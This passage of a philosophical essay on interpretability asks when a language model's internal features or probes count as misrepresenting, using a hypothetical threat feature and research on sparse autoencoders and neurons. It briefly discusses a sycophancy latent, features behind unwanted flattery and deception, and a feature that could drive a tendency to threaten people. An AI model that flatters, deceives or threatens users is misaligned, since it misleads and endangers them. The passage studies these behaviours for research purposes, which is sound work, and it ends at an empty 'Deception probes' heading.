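A more general objection is that training may select whole networks, so that no single feature has a function of its own. One reply is that natural selection also acts on whole animals, yet hearts have functions because pumping blood made a difference to which animals survived. Gradient descent is in one respect finer-grained than natural selection, because it calculates a separate adjustment for every weight, whereas an animal with a strong heart and weak lungs survives or dies as a unit.

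A normal training run has no rival networks, though. The gradient measures how the loss would change if the network were slightly different, but those variants never exist. If functions require competition between actual variants, gradient descent doesn't provide them. Dalla Riva's evolutionary results concern competition between whole models, and assume that models inherit traits, vary and undergo selection. But Dretske and Shea don't require competition. The rat in the example has no rivals, and its internal state acquires a function because feedback strengthened that state's connection to the lever.

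A harder problem is that features don't contribute independently. Suppose two features fire on the same 290 inputs and the network needs only one of them. Switching off either one alone doesn't change the loss, but switching off both raises it by 25 units. If we tested each feature separately, we would conclude that neither has a function, which is like concluding that kidneys are useless because people can live with one. So we can't dismiss a feature as a mere side effect, like the thumping of the heart, just because removing it from the finished network doesn't raise the loss. We would also need to know that the feature didn't reduce the loss during training and that no other feature compensated for its removal.

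It is also unclear which directions could have functions. We can calculate how moving along any direction changes the loss, because the effect is a weighted sum of the effects of individual neurons. For example, one direction lies halfway between the threat feature and an unrelated feature for Korean text that is at a right angle to it. On a threat where the Korean feature makes no difference, moving along this mixed direction changes the loss about 71% as fast as moving along the threat feature. The mixed direction therefore seems to deserve some of the credit for reducing the loss on threats, though nobody would call it a detector. Training history can help determine what a vehicle represents, but we need other evidence, such as which directions later layers respond to, to decide what the vehicles are. This problem especially affects the latents of sparse autoencoders, because researchers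 choose those directions after the network has been trained.

Shea's account is less exposed to these difficulties because it assigns task functions to the outputs of the whole system, not to its components. The network must have a history of feedback that favoured, say, refusing to help with threats, but a feature then represents threats if its relation to them helps explain how the network refuses. This holds even if the feature's own contribution is hard to separate from those of its neighbours. However, the account depends on describing the network's task correctly, and a language model has many tasks, such as writing crime novels, answering questions about software and refusing to help blackmailers.

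Another worry is that the conditions are too easy to satisfy. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their argument, Wojciech Kryszak compares language models with PID controllers, which hold an oven at a set temperature or a motor at a set speed. Engineers tune these controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, so it seems that those states should have contents too. Goldstein and Levinstein accept something like this, since they allow that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions for representation to some degree. This consequence is tolerable for our purposes, because we already say that a thermostat is wrong about the temperature without inferring that it has a mind.

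### Copies, accidents and untrained networks

If functions come from history, two physically identical things can differ in what they represent. Many people find it absurd that Swampman, an accidental duplicate of a person, could talk about dinner without having any thoughts about food.

A copied network has its weights because the original had them, and the original had them because of training. The copy therefore inherits its functions, much as a newborn animal does, and is not a Swampman. If the threat feature misfires on an input in the original, it also misfires on that input in every copy. Swampman's counterpart would be a random set of weights that happened to match those of a trained network. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the chance of this is 1 in 2 to the power of 16 billion, so we can ignore it in practice.

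The accidental network still raises a problem of principle. It would fire on the same 290 inputs and give the same answers as the trained network, yet on an etiological theory the trained network has made 200 errors and the accidental one has made none. This distinction doesn't help predict what either network will do next. Defenders of the theory have to say that content instead explains why a network has a feature that leads to refusals. That explanation involves threats for the trained network and only luck for the accidental one.

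Shea's stabilizing processes make the gap smaller for living things. An animal that came into existence by accident would begin to acquire functions as soon as its behaviour kept it alive or brought it useful feedback. But a language model that arose the same way, with frozen weights, would have no functions until somebody trained it further, however well it answered questions.

Untrained networks are a more practical case, because every training run starts with one. Among the many directions in a randomly initialized network, some will be slightly more active on threats than on other text. None of them has the function of detecting threats, so none of them can misfire. Training then strengthens one of these directions because doing so lowers the loss, which is very close to what Dretske meant by recruiting an indicator. This process is gradual, so the direction doesn't become capable of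 error at any particular step. The share of its response to threats that is due to training rather than luck grows from almost nothing after one update to nearly everything after a million. If functions come from training, they probably come by degrees, and an early firing on "how do I kill this process?" is a mistake only to some degree.

A developer could also skip this process and write a threat feature into the weights by hand, so the feature would have no training history. If it fired on a question about a frozen program, most people would still call that a false alarm, but they would be judging it by what the developer built it to do.

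## Content set by designers, users and interpreters

A doorbell has a function because somebody made it to do something, and a hand-written feature would get its function the same way. But developers don't write the features of a trained network, and usually don't know which ones it contains. If people's aims determine when these features are in error, those aims must somehow apply to parts that nobody planned.

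### Functions for parts nobody knew about

In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the philosophy and psychology conference ESPP (2026), Iwan Williams argues that designers and users can set content. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives things their meanings.) On his account, an AI system's "deployment function" is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text. A component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

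Williams argues that a component can get a function from its designers' intentions even if nobody knows about the component. Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and theirs did because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The builders didn't know this, but in Williams's view the minerals still had the function of forming plates, because that was how they helped to achieve what the builders wanted. Williams is replying to Hurshman, who argued in 2024 that components of opaque networks can't get functions from intentions because engineers have no beliefs about how those components work.

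Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to answer ordinary questions and refuse requests for threats. The threat feature helps by causing refusals when someone asks for a threat. If it does this by carrying information about threats, then carrying that information is its function, and its firing on "how do I kill this process?" is an error by the standard of the company and its users. This standard doesn't depend on training history, the rival standard, so a network that got the same weights by accident would make the same 200 errors once someone put it to the same use.

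Williams thinks this suits interpretability better than training history does. Researchers mostly want to predict and fix failures at the tasks people now use a model for, and these tasks may differ from the one it was trained on.

The same network can have several uses, however, and the errors change with the use.

| Use of the network | Content this use supports | False firings | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
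| Refusing requests for threats | Threat | 200 | 10 |
| Keeping violent language off a children's site | Violent wording | 0 | 210 |
| Collecting figures of speech for a dictionary | Figurative violence | 90 | 200 |

A company could therefore turn 200 errors into successes by selling the network to a different customer. Whether a tool works normally depends on its use, since a thermometer that takes a minute to respond may be fine in a greenhouse and useless in a laboratory. It is stranger for content to depend on use if content is supposed to explain what happens inside the network.

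The aim doesn't always determine the content either. As with the frog and the fly, we can say the feature contributes to refusals by detecting the wording or by detecting the threat.

Unwanted behaviour raises a different problem for this account. Suppose training produced a feature that makes the chatbot flatter people, which nobody wants. The feature contributes to no deployment function, so on this account it has no representational function and can't misrepresent anything. Yet researchers especially want to understand the features behind unwanted behaviour, such as deception. A defender could reply that flattery keeps people talking, which the company may want, but this reply won't work for every harmful feature. It would be more plausible to say that such features get their functions from training.

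### Labels, loans and stop signs

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also look outside the network for its content. They think the content of an AI system's output is like the value of a coin, which depends on what people do with the coin and can't be explained by examining its metal. They draw on externalism, the view that what our words and thoughts mean depends partly on things outside our heads. On Saul Kripke's version, parents name a baby, other people pick up the name, and each new speaker intends to use it for the same person. Someone can therefore refer to the physicist Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him.

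Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that rates loan applicants. It never names anything and has no intention to follow other people's usage, so they suggest that the labelled cases in its training history could play the same role. People marked old loan files "high risk" or "low risk", and training adjusted the network to match those marks, so its output means *high risk*.

Suppose a programmer wrongly labels three people, A, B and C, as high risk. Does the output now mean *high risk*, or *high risk, or one of A, B and C*? This is the disjunction problem again, with labels in place of causes. The mistakes can change the content if it is whatever the cases labelled high risk have in common, but not if it is the property the programmer meant to label.

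This account applies most directly to probes, because researchers usually train them on labelled examples. Suppose they label 1,000 messages and carelessly mark five software questions as threats. They meant to mark threats, so by that standard the probe is wrong if it fires on a violently worded question about a frozen program. The probe is right if its content is instead whatever the marked messages have in common, and that turns out to be violent wording, as it may. The intended property seems the better choice, because otherwise careless labelling could make a bad probe count as accurate.

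Nobody labelled examples for the threat feature itself. When raters help fine-tune a chatbot, they judge whole answers. Cappelen and Dever discuss outputs and leave internal states for later work. To apply their theory to a feature, we would first have to work out what a refusal means and then use something like Williams's account to determine what the feature contributes to it.

When different rules for assigning content conflict, Cappelen and Dever favour the one that gives the interpreters the most knowledge. They adapt this idea from Timothy Williamson, who proposed maximizing the knowledge of the person whose words we are interpreting. Suppose Alex believes that faces reveal character, looks at Bea, and says, "She is brave, honest and kind." Bea is none of these things, but a stranger in New Zealand is all three. On Williamson's proposal, "she" refers to Bea, because Alex can know things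 about Bea by looking at her and knows nothing about the stranger. If we instead made as many of Alex's beliefs true as possible, we would have to say, absurdly, that "she" refers to the stranger.

The interpreter's version of this rule, extended to the threat feature, seems to favour *violent wording*. An operator who reads the 290 firings that way gets 290 true beliefs. Reading them as *threat* gives 90 true beliefs and 200 false ones, and arguably no knowledge, because the source is so unreliable. If the content is *violent wording*, the firing on the frozen program would be correct, although it was an error by the standard of the chatbot's deployment. But the operator wanted to know about threats, and could have noticed the violent wording by reading the message.

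Cappelen and Dever do allow purposes to play a role in determining content. Suppose SmartCredit often makes extreme mistakes about bitcoin speculators, so that its output could mean either *high risk* or *bitcoin speculator, or high risk*. If the bank never lends to speculators, *high risk* has an advantage, because it gives the bank a good reason to turn down other applicants. If the bank does lend to speculators, the case for the disjunctive content is stronger, because more of the classifications would be true. So a change in lending policy could change what a score means, which is surprising even for an externalist. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) hold that the facts that determine content for AI systems will differ to some extent from those that determine it for us.

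One could instead assign features no content and treat a firing only as evidence, in which case a firing would never be an error. In the example, the firing raises the chance of a threat from 1% to 31%, and an operator can act on that without deciding what the feature means.

Cappelen and Dever doubt that this is much simpler. They imagine a network that is supposed to detect stop signs but fails when someone sticks a few bits of coloured tape on one. This is a misclassification only if the network was a stop sign detector. Otherwise, the tape shows that it was tracking some obscure property of the image that usually accompanied stop signs. If we don't know what that property is, we have little reason to trust the network as evidence about new signs. They suspect that a good theory of when to trust it would be close to a theory of content. They are right that the evidence might not carry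 over to new cases, but a theory of content might not solve this. Even if we were sure that the feature meant *threat*, the 31% figure wouldn't hold on a programmers' forum.

### From an active concept to a false belief

In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis imagined working out what a man named Karl believes, wants and means, given complete knowledge of Karl as a physical system. Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem the year before, using only facts about behaviour. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, poses the problem for neural networks, where the task is to work out a system's goals and picture of the world from its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. Lewis didn't expect anyone to have complete physical knowledge of Karl, but we can come close to having it for a network.

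Chalmers divides the main theories of content into those based on information (what causes a state) and those based on use (what the state causes). Information-based theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use-based theories handle abstract concepts better but often leave content indeterminate, so philosophers increasingly combine the two. In the threat example, information-based theories favour *violent wording* as the feature's content, while use-based theories favour *threat* if all the feature does is trigger refusals.

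Interpretivists also rely on use, but they attribute whatever beliefs and goals make the best sense of the whole system's behaviour. If the chatbot answers the question about the frozen program by urging the user not to hurt anyone, the best explanation may be that it mistakenly believed the question was a threat. If it explains how to open the task manager, its behaviour gives us no reason to attribute that belief, even though the feature was active.

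Davidson's version of interpretation uses a principle of charity, by which we prefer interpretations that make more of a subject's beliefs true. Charity would favour *violent wording* if we interpreted each firing on its own, because that reading makes all 290 firings correct. It may not favour that reading if we interpret the whole chatbot, because we also have to explain why something that merely noticed violent words would tell a programmer not to hurt anyone.

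Chalmers also points out that finding an active concept is not enough to identify a belief. A network in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition, such as "this message is a threat", could be something the system believes, wants, considers 20% likely, or supposes for the sake of argument. Chalmers calls these relations to a proposition "attitudes", and uses the word broadly enough that we don't have to decide whether networks have minds.

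An active concept of a threat can be true or false only if the network applies it to something, such as the user's message. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues on how language models do this with names and places. Given a text that says where several people live, a model seems to link Greg to Italy by giving the vectors for "Greg" and "Italy" matching values in one part of the activation space. To show that a model had classified a message as a threat, researchers could look for a similar link between its representation of the message and the threat feature. They would also have to rule out a link representing that the message is not a threat.

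That would give us a false proposition, but perhaps not yet a mistake. Cappelen and Dever describe how the philosophers Scott Soames and Peter Hanks disagree about this. Hanks thinks that applying a property to a thing is already correct or incorrect, so a network that links *threat* to the programmer's message has made an error. Soames thinks that we can apply a property without committing ourselves, as when we imagine a green door as red. On his view, the network has made an error only if it also accepts that the message is a threat, for example by using that as a reason to refuse. Soames's view fits chatbots better, since a model may have to represent the idea that a message is a threat in order to reject that idea.

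However, a signal can be false without separate parts for the subject and the property. A beaver's slap on the water is a false alarm when there is no danger, although no part of the slap means "here" and no part means "danger". Cappelen and Dever mention wasps trained with sugar to fly towards the smell of explosives. On Hanks's view, flying towards an object is itself a way of classifying it. If activity in the threat feature normally leads straight to a refusal, the activity may already mean "this message is a threat", in which case it is false when a programmer asks about a frozen program. If later layers usually check other evidence before refusing, it is more plausible that the activity only raises the idea of a threat.

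Some features may not correspond to concepts at all. Chalmers gives the example of a "sycophancy" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. A person can flatter others without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, and a model presumably can too. If the "threat" feature were active whenever the model's own reply was becoming menacing, it might be part of a tendency to threaten people and have no correctness condition. Researchers would have good reason to worry about the feature even if it could not be wrong about anything.

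### Accepting less definite content

In her deflationary account of content, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that a computational theory of a system strictly needs only the mathematical function that each part computes. Descriptions in everyday terms, such as *edge* or *threat*, belong to a "gloss" that theorists add to explain how the computation helps the system do something we care about. The appropriate gloss depends partly on what the theorist wants to explain.

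In mathematical terms, a latent only computes a weighted sum of activations. By this standard all 290 firings are correct, because the computer calculated the sum properly each time. A wrong sum from a faulty chip would be an error. A researcher who wants to explain the chatbot's refusals might add the gloss *threat* and count 200 errors, while a colleague who studies how the model processes vocabulary might use *violent wording* and count none. On Egan's account they needn't disagree, because the everyday content depends on the purpose of the explanation. Bergman instead holds that the state itself has several contents. For Egan, some glosses are still unacceptable, such as *cake recipe*, which wouldn't help explain anything the feature does.

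Something can also be a belief to a greater or lesser degree. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating an internal state of a language model as a belief. Roughly, the state should track the truth on matters the model could be expected to know (accuracy), obey the rules of logic and probability (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and affect what the model does (use). Coherence and uniformity come in degrees. Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, partly because many structures in a network are likely to be approximately coherent.

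The running example also shows why accuracy isn't enough. If firing means there is a threat and not firing means there isn't, the feature is right on 97.9% of the 10,000 inputs, but a feature that never fired would be right on 99%. To test coherence, we could give the model both "this message is a threat" and "this message is not a threat". If the feature measures the probability the model assigns to each sentence, the two readings should add up to 1. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, the feature is probably responding to the idea of a threat in both sentences, and it doesn't represent a belief about either.

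Uniformity is more of a problem. Suppose the feature reliably separates threats from harmless messages in emails but not in questions about software. We could say that the model has beliefs about threats in general and is often wrong about software, or that it has such beliefs only about emails. On the second reading, the feature's firing on the frozen program isn't a false belief, because the model has no belief there. As with "this or that" contents, we can remove errors by narrowing what the state is supposed to cover. Chalmers suggests a way to limit this. If a system stably gives the same wrong answer, it plausibly has a false belief, but if its answer depends on how we phrase the question, it may have no stable belief. So we could replace "kill" with "stop" or "end" in the question about the program. If the feature stops firing, its earlier firing was probably a reaction to the word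 "kill" and not a false belief about what the user wanted.

So far we have assumed that a feature can have content by itself. Holists about meaning deny this and hold that each item's meaning depends on its relations to many or all of the others. Language models seem to support holism because they arrange words by similarity, so that "king" is close to "queen" and "prince". But the discovery of interpretable latents suggests an alternative, in which "king" gets its meaning from components such as *royal*, *masculine* and *leader*.

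In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) argues that latents don't refute holism. We can rebuild a network's activations by adding latents together, but that doesn't make the latents components of meaning. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many of the strips will be identical, and we could rebuild all the words from them, but they wouldn't be units of meaning.

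Many latents also don't look like basic meanings. When a small model processes the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four latents are noticeably active. Their labels are the word "grow" and its forms, words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs related to the body. The latent for "grow" captures most of the word's meaning, so the others add little. Grindrod concludes that we should treat latents and words as items in a single network of similarities.

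Grindrod also discusses a defect called feature absorption, which shows that a latent's apparent errors can depend on other latents. Because autoencoders are trained to use as few latents as possible, a latent may represent *women's names other than "Lily"* if another latent already covers "Lily". Similarly, if the 10 threats our feature misses are all ransom notes, and another latent fires on ransom notes, then our feature may represent *threats other than ransom notes*. It would then be correct not to fire on those 10, but its 200 firings on figures of speech would still be errors.

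We can't tell from this kind of holism alone whether a firing is an error. Knowing that "threat" is close to "insult" and far from "recipe" may help us understand what the feature means, but we also need a rule for when it should be active. Holism could also make content less stable, because retraining other parts of a model could change a feature's neighbours, and so its meaning, even if it fires on exactly the same inputs. Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a similar worry about comparing meanings across systems. Grindrod and colleagues reply that two systems give a word a similar meaning to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. A threat feature that kept nine of its ten nearest neighbours after retraining would then mean almost the same as before.

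### Whether a borrowed standard is about the model

There is an objection to using people's aims to decide what counts as an error. If the firing is wrong only because a company wants to catch threats, or because a researcher chose the label "threat", then the error seems to be a fact about the company or the label, not about the model. We could remove the error by changing the label, without changing anything inside the network. So this is not the kind of error Petersen wanted, in which a state is wrong by its own standards rather than ours.

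The reply is that our aims determine what we ask, but not the answer. The Romans wanted durable concrete, but that didn't make the plates form, and scientists had to discover that the plates mattered. Similarly, once we ask how the chatbot refuses requests for threats, facts about the network determine whether this feature contributes and on which inputs it fails. If the refusals didn't depend on the feature at all, it wouldn't have the function of detecting threats for those refusals, whatever its label was. Egan's glosses also have to fit what the network computes and the circumstances in which it does so.

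This is a good reply when we want to know why a product fails at its job. An operator who has to decide whether an alarm was false doesn't need the model to have a standard of its own. But Chalmers wants to know what a system believes and what it is trying to do, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants to start a war. We can't learn which one we have from its developers' intentions. We can know that a company deployed the chatbot to refuse threats without knowing whether the chatbot took "how do I kill this process?" for a threat.

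## Measurements of when features and probes fire

Researchers usually approach that kind of question by running a large collection of texts through a network, recording when a feature is active, and comparing the record with the feature's label. These comparisons can't directly show how the chatbot interpreted the question. But they can weaken some of the five explanations of a benign firing, especially the two in which the researchers' tools are at fault: either the latent poorly estimates the model's own feature, or the label is wrong.

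### How often a firing fits the label

A latent's specificity is how often its firings fit its label, and its sensitivity is how often the labelled property makes it fire. In the running example, the feature has a specificity of 31% and a sensitivity of 90% if its label is "threat", and 100% and 58% if its label is "violent wording". (Doctors use "specificity" for the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. In that sense the feature labelled "threat" would score 98%, because it is inactive on 9,700 of the 9,900 inputs without a threat.)

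Many published checks of a label combine the two quantities in one score. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a typical version in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. One language model reads up to 15 of the passages that most activate a latent and writes a short description. A second model receives the description and 100 passages, 50 that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. It guesses which passages activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct guesses.

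In our example, a perfect judge would score 99% with the description "violent wording" and 65% with "threat". Only about 16 of 50 inputs that activate the feature would be threats, so a judge using "threat" would get the other 34 wrong. A judge using "violent wording" would get all 50 right. It would also get nearly all the random inputs right, because only about 2% of the inputs that don't activate the feature contain violent words. The feature doesn't activate on 42% of all violently worded inputs, but this barely lowers the score. A description can therefore score very well even if the feature doesn't activate on many of the texts that fit the description.

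A low score is still good evidence against a label. If "threat" scored 65%, a researcher should look for a better description before concluding that the feature is wrong. But a researcher who always adopts the highest-scoring description will tend to count errors as successes, much as the mutual-information calculation did.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the activation level we count as firing. Suppose 85 of the threats and 15 of the figures of speech activate our feature strongly. If we count only strong activations, specificity rises from 31% to 85%, sensitivity falls only from 90% to 85%, and we stop counting 185 supposed errors. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic, and weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines and other technology of the period. We could call the weak responses errors, or take them to show that the neuron represents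 something broader than the ship. Raising the cutoff excludes these responses from the count but doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

### Texts that should activate a latent but don't

Reading the passages that activate a latent can't reveal what the latent misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tried to measure these misses without written descriptions of the latent, because an inaccurate description and an unreliable latent can produce the same results. They collected 15 short passages that activated each latent and asked a language model to write 10 new ones like them. They defined sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated the latent.

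They applied the method to a million-latent autoencoder for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They sampled 10,000 latents and excluded those that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were cut short, which left 2,061. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

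Flaws in the new passages don't seem to explain why the latents failed to activate. Annotators compared passages with a latent's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it.

Only 6% of the well-described latents were seriously unreliable, firing on half or fewer of the new passages. However, the exclusions removed about four fifths of the sample and probably favoured simple latents. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, even though researchers build larger ones to capture finer distinctions.

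The method avoids written descriptions, but it still relies on a language model to judge which new texts resemble the old ones. If the model were given only ransom notes and menacing emails, it would write new threats, and our feature would fire on about 90% of them. If it were given a random sample of the 290 inputs instead, it would write more figures of speech than threats, and the feature would fire on only about 62% of the new texts, because the two results assume different contents for the feature.

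### Why latents stay silent

Some of the unreliability comes from the way autoencoders choose which latents to activate. One popular design scores every latent, keeps only the k highest scores, and sets any negative ones among those to zero. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders of this kind on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and checked which latents stayed active when they paraphrased a text. Among rare latents, defined as those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, the average chance of staying active was 64.5% when k was 32 and 49.7% when k was 128. The number of latents in the autoencoder made almost no difference.

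Allowing more latents to be active (a larger k) helped the autoencoder approximate the network more accurately but made its rare latents less reliable. Scores near the cutoff were closer together, so a small change in wording could push a latent out. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94% of cases, and those furthest above it in 0.6%. Huang and colleagues then changed the training so that latents active on a text would keep their rank on a paraphrase, which raised the sensitivity of rare latents by almost 9 percentage points. Since the network hadn't changed, at least that much of the unreliability came from the autoencoder.

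This result doesn't overturn the finding that larger autoencoders have less sensitive latents. The largest autoencoder in this comparison had 12,288 latents, not a million, and the Gemma autoencoders use a separate threshold for each latent instead of a fixed number of active latents.

This kind of competition could also make a latent fire on benign text. A threat latent with a small positive score might pass the cutoff on a short question about software because few other latents scored higher, but fall below it on a long, menacing email that strongly activated many others. Neither result would be a mistake by the network, because the cutoff exists only in the autoencoder.

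Feature absorption can also prevent a general latent from firing. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a "math" latent fails to fire on a text because an "algebra" latent fires instead.

This happens because training penalizes the total strength of the latents. Suppose the network represents an algebra text as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for mathematics in general and one for what is specific to algebra. An autoencoder could reproduce this with two latents, each at a strength of 1, for a total of 2. It could also use a single algebra latent that points halfway between the two directions, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but the second has a smaller penalty, so the autoencoder learns to leave the math latent off when the text is about algebra.

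The math latent then looks unreliable, but no information is missing, because the algebra latent's direction includes the component for mathematics in general. To check whether absorption explains why our feature misses the 10 threats, a researcher would look for another latent that fires on them and whose direction overlaps with the threat latent's.

Absorption can't directly explain the 200 benign firings, but it can lead to a bad label. If narrower latents fire on the most typical threats in place of the general latent, the general latent fires mainly on atypical ones, and a researcher who reads those examples may misjudge what the latent is for.

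### Whether a latent is a unit of the network

A latent's errors are the network's errors only if the latent corresponds to something in the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoders find a "canonical" set of features, one that is unique and complete and whose features can't be divided further.

Researchers tested the completeness of a small autoencoder for GPT-2 by adding latents from a larger one. Some latents made the smaller autoencoder less accurate because they duplicated what it already had. Others made it more accurate, so it must have been missing something. For example, one latent in the larger autoencoder fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller one had no close equivalent.

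To test whether latents can be divided, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first autoencoder's latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system included a part for Californian cities. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions.

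A latent with a component for Californian cities might well respond weakly to a text about San Jose. Similarly, a threat latent with a component for demands that something stop might respond to a question about a frozen program. It would fire because of how the autoencoder had bundled the components together.

Leask and colleagues attribute this bundling to the pressure to use few latents. An autoencoder can represent a blue square with one "blue square" latent instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square", even if the network represents colour and shape separately. A larger autoencoder can therefore find features that a smaller one missed and still match the network's own units less closely in other respects. They conclude that no single size is right for every purpose, though they studied only two fairly small models and no very large autoencoders.

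This makes it hard to count a network's errors. Suppose a larger autoencoder replaces our feature with two latents, one that fires on the 90 threats and another on the 200 figures of speech. The first has no false firings, so changing the autoencoder has removed 200 apparent errors without changing the network. We can't attribute those errors to the network unless we have a reason to prefer the smaller autoencoder.

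Autoencoders that account for the same share of the variance can differ widely in how many of the true directions they recover. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents. When some directions were much more common than others, as features in real networks seem to be, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

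They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B while keeping the latents' directions close to random starting points. These latents scored 0.88 on the description test, compared with 0.90 for ordinary latents. They also looked for the single latent that best predicted a property of a text, such as its language or topic. The average accuracy was 0.69 for the restricted autoencoders and 0.72 for ordinary ones. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will match almost any property by chance.

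The "close to random" directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees during training, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions. In a stricter version that fixed the weights determining what each latent responds to, except its threshold, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against autoencoders, which seems right. A latent can have a label that fits well without matching anything the network uses as a unit.

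### Repeated training and chance matches

Another check is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random start and see whether the same latent appears. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for ten models and looked especially at the latents whose removal did the most damage. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 of these had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

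In many models, a few enormous activations make most of the variance lie along a single direction. Each training run rebuilds that direction from a different set of latents, so most of the top latents don't match between runs. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training, the share of top latents that matched rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. But the share across whole autoencoders remained between 44% and 68%, so many ordinary latents still don't reappear.

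If a threat latent appeared in every run and always fired on the question about the frozen program, the false alarm probably wouldn't be an accident of one run. It might still come from a bias that all the runs share, such as a tendency to bundle parts together.

A latent can also match a label by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a statistical method for this problem. Each latent gets a "knockoff", an artificial variable that imitates its correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the label. A model then tries to predict the label from the latents and knockoffs together, giving each latent a weight β and its knockoff a weight β′. The latent's score is

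W = |β| − |β′|

A latent with no real connection to the label is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one. The number of large negative scores therefore indicates how many of the large positive scores are due to luck. The method picks the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

which should keep false discoveries to about 10% on average.

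Enkhbayar tested whether 512 of the most active latents from Pythia-70M, a very small research model, were associated with positive or negative sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Of the 512 latents, 129 passed, so at most 11 others can have had equally large negative scores. The guarantee is only approximate here because the knockoffs came from a bell-curve model, which doesn't fit latents that are often exactly zero.

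The test measures only whether a latent helps to predict sentiment, so an excellent latent for baseball could fail it. The paper's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations therefore doesn't follow. A similar test could show that our feature's match with threats isn't a coincidence. But the feature would very likely pass a test for violent wording as well, so the result wouldn't help us choose between those two contents.

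### Single neurons

A neuron is part of the network, so measuring its activation doesn't depend on an autoencoder's estimate. If single neurons are interpretable, researchers can avoid one of the five explanations. In 2023 this looked unlikely. Cammarata recalls that in the small model Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

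By late 2026 the prospects looked much better. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Another 7% or so seem to have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as a single job, so we can't use them as independent evidence of whether a neuron that responds to both threats and figures of speech has one job or two.

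In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which rarely contains near misses. A harder test for a "threat" neuron would compare threats with questions about killing computer processes.

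They also found that strong activations have most of the effect. When they set the weakest 92% of activations in the model's expert layers to zero, its loss rose by only 2.9%. A weak activation on a question about a frozen program may therefore hardly affect the answer, whether or not the activation is an error. But the share of neurons that matter varies between models. inneratom-ai found that, with the same permitted rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%.

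A neuron can seem less coherent than it is when judged only by what it responds to. Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron contributes to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated firings were predictions that the word "boat" would come next. An automated tool had missed this because it used only the preceding words. A neuron labelled "threat" from the preceding words alone could be mislabelled for the same reason.

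Tigges and colleagues also group a neuron's firings by which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. They describe a neuron that fires for Colorado but has a rare second group of firings for tornadoes. We could group the 290 firings in the same way. If the figures of speech formed a separate group, the neuron would probably have two separate functions. If they were grouped with the threats, the neuron might be correctly representing violent wording in all of them, or misrepresenting figures of speech as threats.

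### Deception probes

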